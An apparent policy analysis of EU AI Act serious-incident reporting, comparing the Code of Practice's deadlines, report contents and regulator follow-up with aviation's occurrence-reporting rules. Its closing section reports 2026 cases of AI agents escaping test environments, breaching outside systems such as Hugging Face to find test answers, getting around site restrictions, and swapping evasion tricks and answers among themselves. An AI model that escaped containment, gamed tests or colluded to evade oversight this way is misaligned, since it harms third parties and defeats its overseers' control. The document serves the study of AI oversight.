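The Code requires signatories to define who is responsible for managing the response to serious incidents and to promote a "healthy risk culture". One possible sign of such a culture, according to the Code, is that staff actively use internal reporting channels. But the Code does not require the kind of internal reporting system that every aviation organisation must have.

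If an engineer finds logs in which a model tried to switch off its own monitoring, and a manager decides that this was not a serious incident, the engineer has no separate incident system to report it to, although whistleblowing may be possible. A mechanic who disagreed with an airline about a dangerous fault could report it to the aviation authority, and would be legally required to report many such faults to someone.

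Companies also need to find out about harm that happens outside their offices. Under Measure 9.1 of the European Commission's published text, signatories are to consider the methods listed in Measure 3.5 for monitoring a model after its release. Some of these depend on other people coming forward, such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, incident forms, and bug bounties (rewards for people who find flaws).

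With other methods, the company looks for problems itself. It can search public forums, software repositories and known malware for signs of how people use its model, or analyse the model's inputs and outputs with techniques that protect privacy. It can also monitor hidden chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers and that outsiders cannot see.

Signatories only have to "consider" these methods when they look for serious incidents. A company could consider an anonymous reporting channel, decide against it and still comply with this part of Measure 9.1. But signatories must review public sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases.

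Private organisations run the best-known incident databases, which collect cases submitted by the public. These databases can alert a company to an event but often lack the details needed to learn from it, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. The provider's own logs may contain the missing details. One of the Code's recitals therefore stresses that companies must record relevant information before an incident, since it may be lost or overwritten by the time they hear of one.

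Measure 3.5 also requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safety measures. A model is exempt if it qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

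These evaluators can make a dangerous behaviour public even if the company would prefer to keep it quiet. But they study the model itself, so they would not normally see what happened when a hospital or a bank used it.

### Reports from users and other outsiders

Those closest to an AI incident are often users or companies that build products on someone else's model. Users may never contact the company that trained the model. In a European Commission poll of consumers who had problems with a product, 81% reported them to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and only 10% to a government agency. If people behave similarly with AI, a patient harmed by a medical chatbot will complain to the clinic or the app's developer.

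Article 55 does not require the clinic or the app developer to pass the complaint on. Measure 9.1 is meant to bring such information to the provider or the authorities. Signatories must make it easier for users, downstream developers and other third parties to report serious incidents by telling them about direct reporting channels, "if available".

The last two words weaken the duty considerably. A signatory must tell people about a channel that exists, but Measure 9.1 does not require it to create one, and the Code cannot oblige the AI Office to create one either. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, found that some AI developers had no channel for users to report harm, and that existing forms did not always record what had happened.

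Outsiders have some ways to reach the AI Office. Article 89 of the AI Act lets companies that build on another provider's model complain that the provider has broken the Act. Article 90 lets a panel of independent scientists alert the Office to a model that poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Code's chairs asked in July 2025 for a dedicated whistleblower channel, and the Office opened one that November.

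These channels are for suspected violations and dangerous models. None is a general incident system like aviation's voluntary stream, where someone can describe a worrying event without accusing anybody of breaking the law. A hospital that notices in time that a chatbot has suggested the wrong dose may have no reason to think the provider broke the law, but its experience could still help other hospitals.

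Near misses have no channel of their own either, since the Code treats them only as material for risk assessments and other reports. A company could still report one voluntarily, but because the Code has no procedure for such reports, the company could not know in advance what the Office would do with it.

### What other industries suggest

In a paper completed at the research organisation RAND and published in November 2025, Wei and Heim examined which features of existing reporting systems might suit AI. They started with 22 safety-critical industries and kept those with well-documented systems that took reports from at least two types of party. These were nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare.

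The two researchers also reviewed existing proposals for AI incident reporting. Of the 30 academic and policy articles in their final sample, 18 did not discuss whether reporting should be mandatory, and only three covered all the design choices that Wei and Heim considered important. There are seven of these choices:

- whether the system is for learning or for holding someone accountable;
- who submits and who receives the reports;
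- whether it covers safety, security or violations of rights;
- how close to actual harm an event must come;
- whether reporting is mandatory;
- who knows the reporter's identity;
- what the recipient does with the report.

In the industries Wei and Heim studied, mandatory reporting generally applies to severe harm. It can give regulators a great deal of information. By one estimate they cite, manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in the US drug regulator's central database because the law requires it. Mandatory reporting may also make companies more careful. One study found that complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1% where companies had to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general.

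Companies can also take advantage of a duty's wording. Some of the state laws in that study exempted thefts of encrypted data, and companies then did not report thefts in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Companies could similarly decide not to report a stolen AI model because it is unclear whether the theft counts as a "serious incident".

Mandatory reports of severe harm may not be enough to learn from, because such harm is rare. In one hospital study, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Wei and Heim therefore see voluntary reporting as a way to collect the near misses and hazards that a mandatory system leaves out, including from people it does not cover.

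Wei and Heim's main example of success is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since it began in 1975. NASA runs it on behalf of the aviation regulator, removes identifying details from the reports, and has no power over airlines or pilots. The regulator generally cannot use the reports for enforcement. Wei and Heim also credit the decision to involve the industry early.

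A similar American system for railways did much worse. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim are unsure whether AI would resemble aviation or rail. AI developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical information, and their staff have almost no unions to help run a reporting programme, as unions do in American aviation. AI incidents also occur in many industries at once, which makes it harder to decide who should report to whom.

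The EU's aviation rules avoid one problem with the American railway reporting system, which companies could choose not to join. Article 5 requires aviation organisations in the EU to run a voluntary reporting system, and only the individual's decision to report is voluntary. Under a comparable AI rule, companies such as OpenAI and Google would have to set up a reporting system, although their staff would still need to trust it.

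In the usual pattern the paper describes, mandatory systems cover severe harm and near-miss reporting tends to be voluntary. European aviation also differs from this pattern because its mandatory stream already includes many near misses, which leaves fewer for the voluntary stream to capture. The AI rules follow the pattern in limiting mandatory reports to severe harm, but they lack the voluntary system that would normally accompany them, so AI needs a voluntary stream more than aviation does.

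Wei and Heim did not weigh the overall costs and benefits of incident reporting, and they caution that their mostly American examples may not transfer to other countries. They focused on safety and rights, so their conclusions may apply less well to security incidents such as model theft.

### The problem of uneven reports

An important objection to voluntary reporting is that it produces uneven data, because some people report every small problem and others report nothing. If one AI company volunteered 40 near misses in a year and another volunteered two, the first might have a more dangerous model, or it might have better monitoring and more conscientious staff. A regulator that compared the two numbers could punish the more honest company.

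Recital 13 of the aviation regulation raises a related concern that trends drawn from inaccurate data can lead authorities to focus on the wrong problems. Wei and Heim also note that in many reporting systems, most reports come from a single group, such as doctors or manufacturers. The people who report may not be typical of everyone who sees problems.

This is a good reason not to use voluntary reports to measure how common a problem is or to rank companies. But their main use is to reveal hazards that nobody knew about, and a single report can be enough. If one engineer describes a new way for models to escape a certain type of sandbox, other developers can test for it straight away without knowing how often it has happened.

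Some evidence suggests that additional groups of reporters find things that others miss. Wei and Heim cite a study of an emergency department in which healthcare staff identified most of the new incidents, but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers identified others. In US data on collisions between aircraft and wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that also came from other sources. The American aviation system has also produced safety information not available anywhere else.

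The reply does not fully answer the objection, because an authority with limited staff still has to decide which hazards to deal with first, and it helps to know how often each one occurs. Voluntary reporting systems can also fill up with complaints that have little to do with safety, especially if a reporting system for AI were open to every chatbot user. The AI Office could start by accepting reports from a narrower group, such as employees of AI companies, independent evaluators and downstream developers.

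Mandatory reports would be better for counting incidents than voluntary ones, since every company has to follow the same rule. But if only 5 to 15 companies are covered and serious AI incidents are rare, the numbers may be too small to show reliable trends. The AI Office would then lose little by accepting uneven reports, as long as it did not treat a lack of reports from a company as evidence that its models were safe.

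## Deadlines, contents and follow-up of a report

A pilot has 72 hours to report a rejected take-off, and the same limit applies to every other event that the aviation rules require people to report. An AI company that has signed the Code has between two and 15 days, depending on the type of harm. Both systems also call for a fuller report once the organisation has worked out what went wrong. Only the aviation rules require the authority to check whether the organisation's response was adequate.

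### The first report on an AI serious incident

The European Union's *Recital 115*, which explains the AI Act's duty to report "without undue delay", does not say how many days that means. A provider that has not signed the Code must therefore judge for itself how long is too long. Signatories have fixed deadlines under Measure 9.3 of the text that the European Commission published:

| Event to which the model contributed | First report due within |
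|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting deadlines are presumably in calendar days, because the Code sets other deadlines in "business days". A signatory may miss a reporting deadline only in "exceptional circumstances", which the Code does not define.

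The deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved, which can be long after the incident. Suppose a company reads on 1 March that hackers have broken into a water utility, and finds on 20 March that they used its model. Its five days end on 25 March. There is no outer limit, so a company that discovers its model's role a year later can still report on time. This is fair to companies that cannot see everything their customers do, but it also gives companies with poor monitoring more time.

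The wording also creates a problem when a company knows that its model was involved but does not yet suspect that it caused harm. Suppose a company learns on 1 March that a patient who died had asked its chatbot about a dose. It reads the conversation on 15 March and only then suspects that the answer contributed to the death. Under a literal reading, the 10 days ended on 11 March, before the company had a reason to report. It would make more sense to start counting when the company both knows of the involvement and has reason to suspect a causal link, but this is not explicit in the Code.

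A company has 10 days to report a death, twice as long as it has to report a stolen model, probably because a cyberattack can spread while the authorities wait for a report, whereas the cause of a death often takes longer to establish. But a chatbot that has given one person fatal advice may give the same advice to others during those 10 days. The company can correct the model before reporting, and can report early, but the deadline does not require it to do either.

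Different deadlines also mean a provider has to classify the event before it knows how much time it has. When hackers use a model to attack an electricity company, the model's provider has two days to report if the disruption is irreversible and five if the event is only a serious cybersecurity breach. After two days, the electricity company's engineers may not know whether they can restore the damaged equipment. A cautious provider would report within two days and leave gaps in the report, which the Code allows.

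Two days is a short time for a company that has made no preparations. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which compares the safety practices of AI developers, found no published frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, though they may have had internal procedures. OpenAI told the Institute that it had formal incident response plans, staff on call and the ability to withdraw a model update worldwide, which it had used on an update that made GPT-4o too flattering. The Chinese developer Z.ai said it had a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster.

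### The nine items of Measure 9.2

Measure 9.2 lists the information that a signatory must track, document and report:

1. when the incident began and ended, at least approximately;
2. the harm, and the victim or affected group;
3. the chain of events that led to the incident;
4. the model involved;
5. a description of the available material on the model's involvement;
6. what the company has done or intends to do in response, if anything;
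7. what it recommends that the AI Office or national authorities do, if anything;
8. a root cause analysis, which describes the model's outputs that led to the incident and the reasons for them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or that someone got around;
9. any patterns from the company's monitoring that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses.

The first report must cover items 1 to 7. The company can add the root cause analysis and the patterns later, but the final report must include them.

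Signatories need only provide the information "to the best of their knowledge", but they must record in the report anything that is missing. They must also redact information where other EU laws require it. The level of detail should match the severity of the incident. If several similar incidents happen within the reporting period, a signatory may cover them in one set of reports, as long as it meets the deadlines for the first incident.

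In the patient's case, the first report might give the date of the death, the hospital's account of what happened, the name of the model and a description of the saved conversation. The company could add that it has temporarily blocked questions about doses, and recommend that the AI Office alert health authorities. The company would not yet have to explain why the model gave the wrong answer. To find that out, engineers might have to repeat the question hundreds of times, or check whether the hospital's software had altered the question before it reached the model.

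The seventh item is unusual because it lets the company advise its regulator. This could be useful in the first few days, when the company probably understands the model much better than the AI Office does. If a company discovered that criminals were using a trick to get past its safeguards, it could recommend that the Office warn other developers. The company might also recommend that the Office do nothing, and the Office would have to decide how far to trust that advice.

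The nine items do not include the date the company learned of its model's involvement. The AI Office needs that date to tell whether the report arrived on time. A company could mention it in the chain of events, but Measure 9.2 does not require this.

### The Commission's template

The Commission's November 2025 form is available in PDF and Word. According to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025), the Commission intends the form to make reporting consistent and transparent, and to help providers meet their commitments under the Code. A provider that has collected the nine items should have most of what it needs to fill in the form.

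Soon after the template appeared, the law firm act legal pointed out that it lacks a clear field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which one would expect because companies report in stages.

The European Commission's draft form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), has a field for the type of report, with options including initial, follow-up, final, and combined initial and final. It also has space for a reference number from the authority, the date and time the company detected the incident, and the date it became aware that it had to report. These fields let an official match an update to the earlier report and check whether the company met its deadline.

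For now, a covering email could supply the same details, since only a handful of companies are likely to report. If the duty later covered hundreds of models, the AI Office would find it much harder to track reports without standard fields. The Commission could add these by copying a few lines from its other form.

### Updates, the final report and records

Until an incident is resolved, the signatory must send the AI Office an intermediate report at least every four weeks after the first report. Each update should correct earlier information and add any new information available. The final report must cover all nine items and is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

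In the Code's glossary, an incident is resolved when the signatory has "adopted corrective measures to rectify the harm, if possible", and to assess and mitigate the systemic risks related to the incident. A fatal incident can therefore count as resolved if the signatory has assessed and mitigated those risks.

The company decides when it has met this definition, and the AI Office does not have to agree. The company must have adopted measures, but it does not have to show that they work. Suppose two companies have similar cybersecurity breaches on the same day. One installs a new filter on 10 March and considers the matter resolved, so its final report is due by 9 May. The other, perhaps because it is more thorough, keeps investigating and adopts its measures on 30 June, so its report is due by 29 August.

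A company could misuse this flexibility by declaring an incident resolved early to avoid sending updates every four weeks, or by leaving it open to put off the complete root cause analysis indefinitely. The Code limits the second tactic by requiring intermediate reports to include new information as it becomes available, but the AI Office would have trouble knowing that a company had finished an analysis and withheld it.

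A deadline tied to resolution has an advantage, because investigations of AI models can take months and a fixed date might produce final reports that only appear complete. The Code could keep the present rule and add a latest date, with extensions if the AI Office agreed.

Under Measure 9.4, signatories must keep all relevant information they gather for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. The rule covers working material as well as reports, so investigators could return to it if a similar incident happened years later. Regulation 376/2014 sets no comparable retention period, but it requires organisations, national authorities and EASA to store occurrence reports in databases.

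### Aviation's two periods of 72 hours

Under Article 4(7) of the European Union's Regulation 376/2014, individuals who must report an occurrence have 72 hours from when they become aware of it, unless exceptional circumstances prevent them from reporting in time. The organisation must then report as soon as possible, and no later than 72 hours after it becomes aware of the occurrence, under Article 4(8), or Article 4(9) if EASA has certified or approved the organisation. The organisation's deadline has no exception for exceptional circumstances.

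An aviation authority may therefore first hear of an event six days after it happened. Occurrence reporting can be this slow because it exists mainly for learning, and investigators receive separate notice of aviation accidents and serious incidents. The AI rules have no separate emergency procedure, so the same report has to alert the AI Office to a crisis and help it learn from the event. This may be why the shortest AI deadline is two days, although even that is a long time during a fast-moving cyberattack.

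The 72-hour limits apply to mandatory reports. For voluntary reports that may involve a safety risk, organisations only have to inform the authority "in a timely manner".

If the organisation's analysis finds an actual or potential safety risk, the organisation must, within 30 days of the individual's report, send the authority any preliminary results and the action it plans to take. It must send final results, where required, as soon as they are available and "in principle" within three months of the individual's report. Both deadlines also apply to voluntary reports that the organisation has passed on.

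An airline that finds no risk does not have to send its analysis automatically, which could in theory let it avoid scrutiny. However, Article 13(4) lets the authority request the results for any occurrence it has been told about, and Article 13(5) gives EASA the same right. The AI rules are stricter on this point because a signatory must submit a final report on every serious incident.

### The contents of an aviation report

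Annex I of the aviation regulation requires each report in a database to include at least a headline, a file number, the responsible body, the status of the case, the date, the location, the type of event and a written account. Each report must also classify the occurrence and its level of risk, using a common European scheme.

Further fields depend on what happened. For an event involving an aircraft, they include its registration, model and serial number, the operator, the last departure point, the planned destination, the phase of flight and whether the weather was relevant. If two aircraft came too close, the entry must give the type and class of airspace. If anyone was hurt, it must give the number of fatal, serious and minor injuries, with separate figures for people on the aircraft and on the ground.

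These requirements apply to the database entry, so a captain can report without knowing the aircraft's serial number, and the staff who handle the report can add it. Authorities may enter "unknown" for a detail nobody has supplied, but they should avoid this where possible and complete the entry later. For voluntary reports, the fields are mandatory only "to the best extent possible". Organisations and authorities must also check the quality of their data, particularly whether the stored report is consistent with the information they first collected.

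The AI list covers a single event in more detail than Annex I does. Even the first report should describe the chain of events and the company's response, and the final one must explain the cause. Annex I has no field for cause or corrective action, because those belong to the later analysis. But because thousands of reports use the same Annex I categories, an analyst can search for every event that happened during landing in a certain type of aircraft. That would be nearly impossible if each airline wrote a free-form letter.

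A narrative suits the AI Office while it receives few reports and knows little about how AI incidents happen. But it would already be useful to have some standard fields, such as whether the company was testing the model or had released it, whether the model could use the internet, and whether a person had to approve its actions. These facts are quick to record, and without them the Office could miss a pattern when companies describe similar incidents in different words.

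### Both timetables from the same date

Suppose an airline captain experiences a level bust on 1 March 2027 and takes the full 72 hours to report it. On the same day, an AI company learns that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The airline and the AI company both use all the time they are allowed, and the AI company resolves its incident on 30 June.

| Date in 2027 | Aviation occurrence | AI cybersecurity breach |
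|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The captain becomes aware of the event | The company learns that its model was involved |
| 4 March | The captain reports to the airline | |
| 6 March | | First report due |
| 7 March | The airline's report to the authority due | |
| 3 April | Preliminary results and planned action due | First update due |
| 1 May, 29 May and 26 June | | Further updates due |
| 4 June | Final results due, in principle | |
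| 30 June | | The company resolves the incident |
| 29 August | | Final report due |

The two authorities receive their first reports within a day of each other and the next reports on the same date. But the airline's final results are due about three months after the event, while the AI company has almost six months. The company could have had longer if it had resolved the incident later.

For other types of serious AI incident, a report on an irreversible infrastructure failure would be due by 3 March, one on a death by 11 March, and one on a serious injury by 16 March.

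A prompt first report also brings the later deadlines forward in both systems. If the captain had reported on 1 March, the airline's preliminary results would have been due by 31 March and its final results by 1 June. If the AI company had sent its first report on 2 March, its first update would have been due by 30 March. The quickest reporters therefore have slightly less time for their analysis.

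### What the organisation must do next

Article 13 of the aviation regulation requires each organisation to analyse the occurrences it collects and identify the hazards behind them. It must consider groups of occurrences as well as single events, since five fuselages dented at the same gate probably have a common cause, even though a single dent could be chance. If the analysis shows that corrective or preventive action is needed, the organisation must take it in good time and monitor whether it works. It must also keep staff informed about the results.

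Monitoring matters because the first solution is often wrong. A ground handling company might respond to the dents by retraining its drivers. If the dents continue, the company has to try something else, since the problem may be that drivers cannot see the aircraft's door from the cab. Under Recital 51 of the Regulation, penalties should apply to organisations that fail to analyse the information or address the deficiencies they detect.

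Signatories of the Code must also investigate the causes and effects of AI serious incidents, but mainly to improve their assessment of systemic risks, such as the risk that a model helps someone carry out a large cyberattack. Three other measures describe what may follow.

Under Measure 1.2, companies may have to broaden or deepen their continuous risk assessment after an incident, or start a full assessment. They must also introduce safeguards, which includes "addressing serious incidents as appropriate".

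Measure 1.3 concerns the safety framework, the document that describes how a company manages risk across its models. If an incident gives the company reasonable grounds to believe that the framework is no longer adequate, or that the company is not following it, the company must review the framework without waiting for the annual review. The review must cover any cases in which the company did not follow the framework, and the reasons. If there is a risk of this happening again, the company must plan how to prevent it.

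If a serious incident materially undermines the company's case for a model's safety, Measure 7.6 requires the company to repeat the full risk assessment and update the Model Report "within a reasonable amount of time". The company must then give the AI Office the new version within five business days of final approval.

In the cybersecurity breach from the timetable, the company might have released the model because its tests showed that the safeguards would stop people from using it to break into networks. If the attackers got past those safeguards easily, the case for releasing the model would no longer hold, and the company would have to reassess the risk. If it found the risk unacceptable, Measure 4.2 would require it to strengthen its safeguards and carry out another round of assessment. It would also have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model if necessary. These consequences are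 much stronger than any in Commitment 9.

The wrong dose is a harder case, because a company might reasonably decide that one mistaken medical answer did not change its view of the model's systemic risks, even though a patient died. It would then not have to revise the Model Report because of the incident. It would still have to investigate and address the incident "as appropriate", but the sixth item of Measure 9.2 lets it report that it has done nothing and does not intend to.

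Aviation organisations also have some freedom to decide which action is appropriate. The main difference is that their analysis begins with the hazard that caused the event, whether or not it could lead to a catastrophe. The AI rules are designed for systemic risks and require less when the harm is serious but limited. They also have no direct equivalent of aviation's duty to check that each corrective action has worked. The Code's recitals state that continuously assessing safeguards is important, and a full reassessment should test any new ones, but the company does not have to tell the AI Office whether its response to an incident succeeded.

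### What the authority must do, and what it may do

An aviation authority must take part in the follow-up. Under Article 13(8), the member state or EASA must have access to the organisation's analysis and must "appropriately monitor" the action the organisation takes in response to a risk. If the authority finds the action inadequate, it must ensure that the organisation takes further steps. In the case of the dented aircraft, the authority might insist on sensors or new stopping lines if the training failed.

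When someone reports directly to the authority, Articles 13(6) and 13(7) require the authority to do the analysis itself, decide what action is appropriate, carry it out and monitor the effect. A mechanic who bypasses an airline therefore has some assurance that the authority will examine the report.

Neither Article 55(1)(c) nor the Code requires the AI Office to acknowledge an incident report, analyse it, reply to the company or check its response. The Code could hardly impose such a duty, since it contains commitments by companies. For high-risk systems, however, Article 73(8) of the AI Act requires the national authorities that receive reports to take appropriate measures within seven days. If the AI Office overlooks a report about a general-purpose model, no other regulator can enforce the rules in its place.

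The AI Office has considerable powers if it chooses to act. It can start by requesting documents and information under Article 91, such as the logs behind a company's account of an incident. Mätzler reports that the first formal requests included additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the Office also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding that the documents they had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient.

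Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how. The Commission can demand up to the same access as the company's own employees have to the source code, the model weights and the computers that run the model. It can also require the company to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. This could help show whether a fault remains after the company has declared an incident resolved, since the company would not know which tests to prepare for.

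The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI provider, and whether they have had contracts with one during at least the previous 12 months. Experts with no such ties may be hard to find, because many people who can test advanced models have worked for the companies that build them. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing, according to Mätzler.

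Article 93 allows the Commission to request measures from the company, such as corrective action or steps to reduce a risk, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market. If a company offers commitments, the Commission may make them binding. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do this, it needs an initial finding that the company has infringed the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

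Requiring an infringement could be a problem after an incident, because a company may have followed every rule and still released a model that hurt someone. The Commission can request risk mitigation under Article 93 without finding an infringement, but only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level. An aviation authority has a much lower threshold. It can insist on more action whenever the organisation's response does not properly address an actual or potential safety deficiency, even if nobody has broken the law and the problem affects only one airport.

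The AI Office has few evaluators, and a duty to investigate every report could take them away from the most dangerous models. This is an argument for leaving the Office free to decide which reports to pursue, but a duty as flexible as the one in aviation would avoid much of the problem. Aviation authorities have to monitor the response when an organisation has found a risk, but they can decide how closely to do so. A similar duty for the AI Office could be limited to reading each report, telling the company whether its response looks adequate and recording the reasons. With 5 to 15 companies reporting only serious harm, that should not require many staff.

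## How the incidents of 2026 passed through the AI rules

The first real cases for the AI reporting rules came in 2026. In the four cases below, AI agents (programs in which a model carries out many steps without a person directing each one) reportedly broke into or misused computer systems belonging to others. All four happened before the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but the duty to report already applied.

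### Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers publish AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI agents taking an internal test of hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into part of the platform's systems to find the test's answers. They carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the agents ran on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model.

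The attack fits best under the Code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches, because that category mentions cyberattacks. It is harder to fit under the Act, because it arguably led to none of the harms the Act lists, as Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script*. They add that the Commission's guidelines for providers of general-purpose models count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but are not binding. The Commission therefore reads the Act more broadly, but a company could still challenge that reading in court.

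The Code's five-day deadline started when OpenAI learned of its models' role. According to an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), the attack took place from 11 to 13 July and OpenAI did not notice the breach for days. OpenAI's report was due on 21 July if it first learned of its models' role on 16 July, when Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack, or on 18 July if it already knew on 13 July.

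OpenAI did report the breach to the AI Office, as both Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* and Fischer and Presta state, but neither source gives the date of the report.

The company also published a technical report and let METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, investigate the breach. But the AI Office found the documents it had received insufficient and asked for more.

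Two OpenAI employees gave further details in August at Black Hat, a security conference. According to Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, they said OpenAI had earlier discovered that models under test were sharing ways around their restrictions. OpenAI stopped this, but the models started again within two days and eventually reached Hugging Face. The company's monitoring missed the behaviour, and an unrelated outage revealed it after roughly two months.

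That earlier discovery was probably the best chance to prevent the breach. Under the Code it was at most a near miss, so OpenAI did not have to report it separately to the AI Office. This is fairly strong evidence for the precursor argument in AI, at least for loss of control, because the harmless event and the harmful one had the same cause and happened close together.

### DSEwiki

DSEwiki is a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. In May, thousands of OpenAI agents that were allowed to read the site but not post on it found a way around the restriction, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). They left about 18,000 messages. The agents used them to swap answers to test questions and tricks for escaping their own restrictions, according to AFP's report in Deccan Chronicle, *EU Probing OpenAI Agents'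 Takeover of German Site* (2026).

None of the Code's four groups clearly covers the wiki incident. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, noted that the Code sets deadlines, but not for this kind of event. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. OpenAI could have treated the way the agents got around the site's restrictions as a cyberattack, but it is hard to call unwanted messages on a dormant wiki a "serious" breach.

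Outside researchers made the incident public on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the next day. The company called it misalignment, meaning that the models had behaved in ways their developer did not intend. According to The Next Web, Reuters had already established that OpenAI's leaders knew about the incident weeks before they said anything. If the five-day deadline applied, it had probably passed by the end of August.

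News organisations disagree on whether OpenAI filed a report. On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told journalists that the Commission had received one, but would not say when OpenAI had sent it. On 18 September, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident.

Regnier was speaking on the record in response to this incident, so OpenAI probably did file something. AFP, Reuters and the Belgian agency Belga all carried his statement, but their reports count as one piece of evidence because all three quoted him. The report from OpenAI may have arrived only after the researchers had published their findings.

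If OpenAI filed a report, it is unclear whether the company believed the law required it. The Code has no procedure for voluntary reports, so a company that wants to tell the AI Office about a lesser event has to use the same form it would use to report a death. The Commission could then easily mistake a cautious company for one that has had a serious AI incident.

Regnier said incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about the measures they planned to take. The Commission was looking into the matter and stayed in contact with OpenAI, but announced no enforcement step.

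### RubyGems

RubyGems is an online registry of software for the programming language Ruby. In September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts.

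A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in touch with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report.

That may have been within the rules. If OpenAI's account is right, there was nothing to report. Even if the researchers are right that the agents attempted a cyberattack, a failed attempt is probably only a near miss. OpenAI would have had a clear reason to report only if the agents had broken in. The Code's standard of reasonable suspicion gives no guidance for cases where the company doubts that the incident happened.

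The researchers published their account on 11 September. If OpenAI first learned of the event from them and the five-day deadline applied, its report was due on 16 September, two days before Euractiv's article. By then the Commission could enforce the duty to report.

Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly, since the only event the company reported, the Hugging Face breach, appears to be the most serious. That inference depends on Euractiv's statement that OpenAI did not report DSEwiki. If Regnier was right, OpenAI did report that milder event, and its silence on RubyGems probably has more to do with the disputed facts than with a narrow interpretation. In the same week, OpenAI disclosed further cases of misalignment and announced an internal framework for reporting such incidents faster.

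### Anthropic and three outside organisations

On 31 July, ten days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic later published a detailed account of the incidents.

The cybersecurity group applies here for the same reason as in the Hugging Face case, and the Act's list of harms raises the same doubt. Anthropic must have known of its models' role by 31 July, so a report within the Code's deadline would have reached the AI Office by 5 August.

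It is not publicly clear whether Anthropic filed a formal incident report, but it did give the AI Office some documents. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, which is based on Euronews' reporting, Constantin (2026) writes that both companies handed over their documents voluntarily.

The word "voluntarily" is odd here because the law may have required the companies to send the documents. The companies may have sent them as extra material alongside formal reports, or neither company may have accepted that it had a duty to report. The difference matters for later cases because a company that informs the AI Office as a courtesy may feel free not to do so next time.

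An incident in Australia suggests how long companies may wait when they feel no pressure to report. After one of OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, the company took a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation. The Code provides for an incomplete first report so that companies can report before they finish investigating.

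Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public almost two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. An outside tester running a model may be the first to learn of an incident, but Article 55 requires only the model's provider to report it.

### The Commission's questions

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, told the AI Act's Scientific Panel on 9 October that the AI Office had sent its first requests for information in August to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered the companies' security, external evaluation of their models, and how they monitor the models' use. On security, the AI Office wanted to know whether companies ran their models in environments the models could not break out of.

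Euronews reported on 14 October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the Hugging Face breach and the three hacked organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates these requests to October, so they were probably a second round. The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected any EU-based organisations.

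The members of the Scientific Panel told Virkkunen that leading developers were investing in ever more powerful models without adequate security and safety practices. They were also concerned that many incidents might go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny.

In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a report by the news outlet Rapporteur on what it asked:

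- how many incidents had happened;
- where they had affected the EU;
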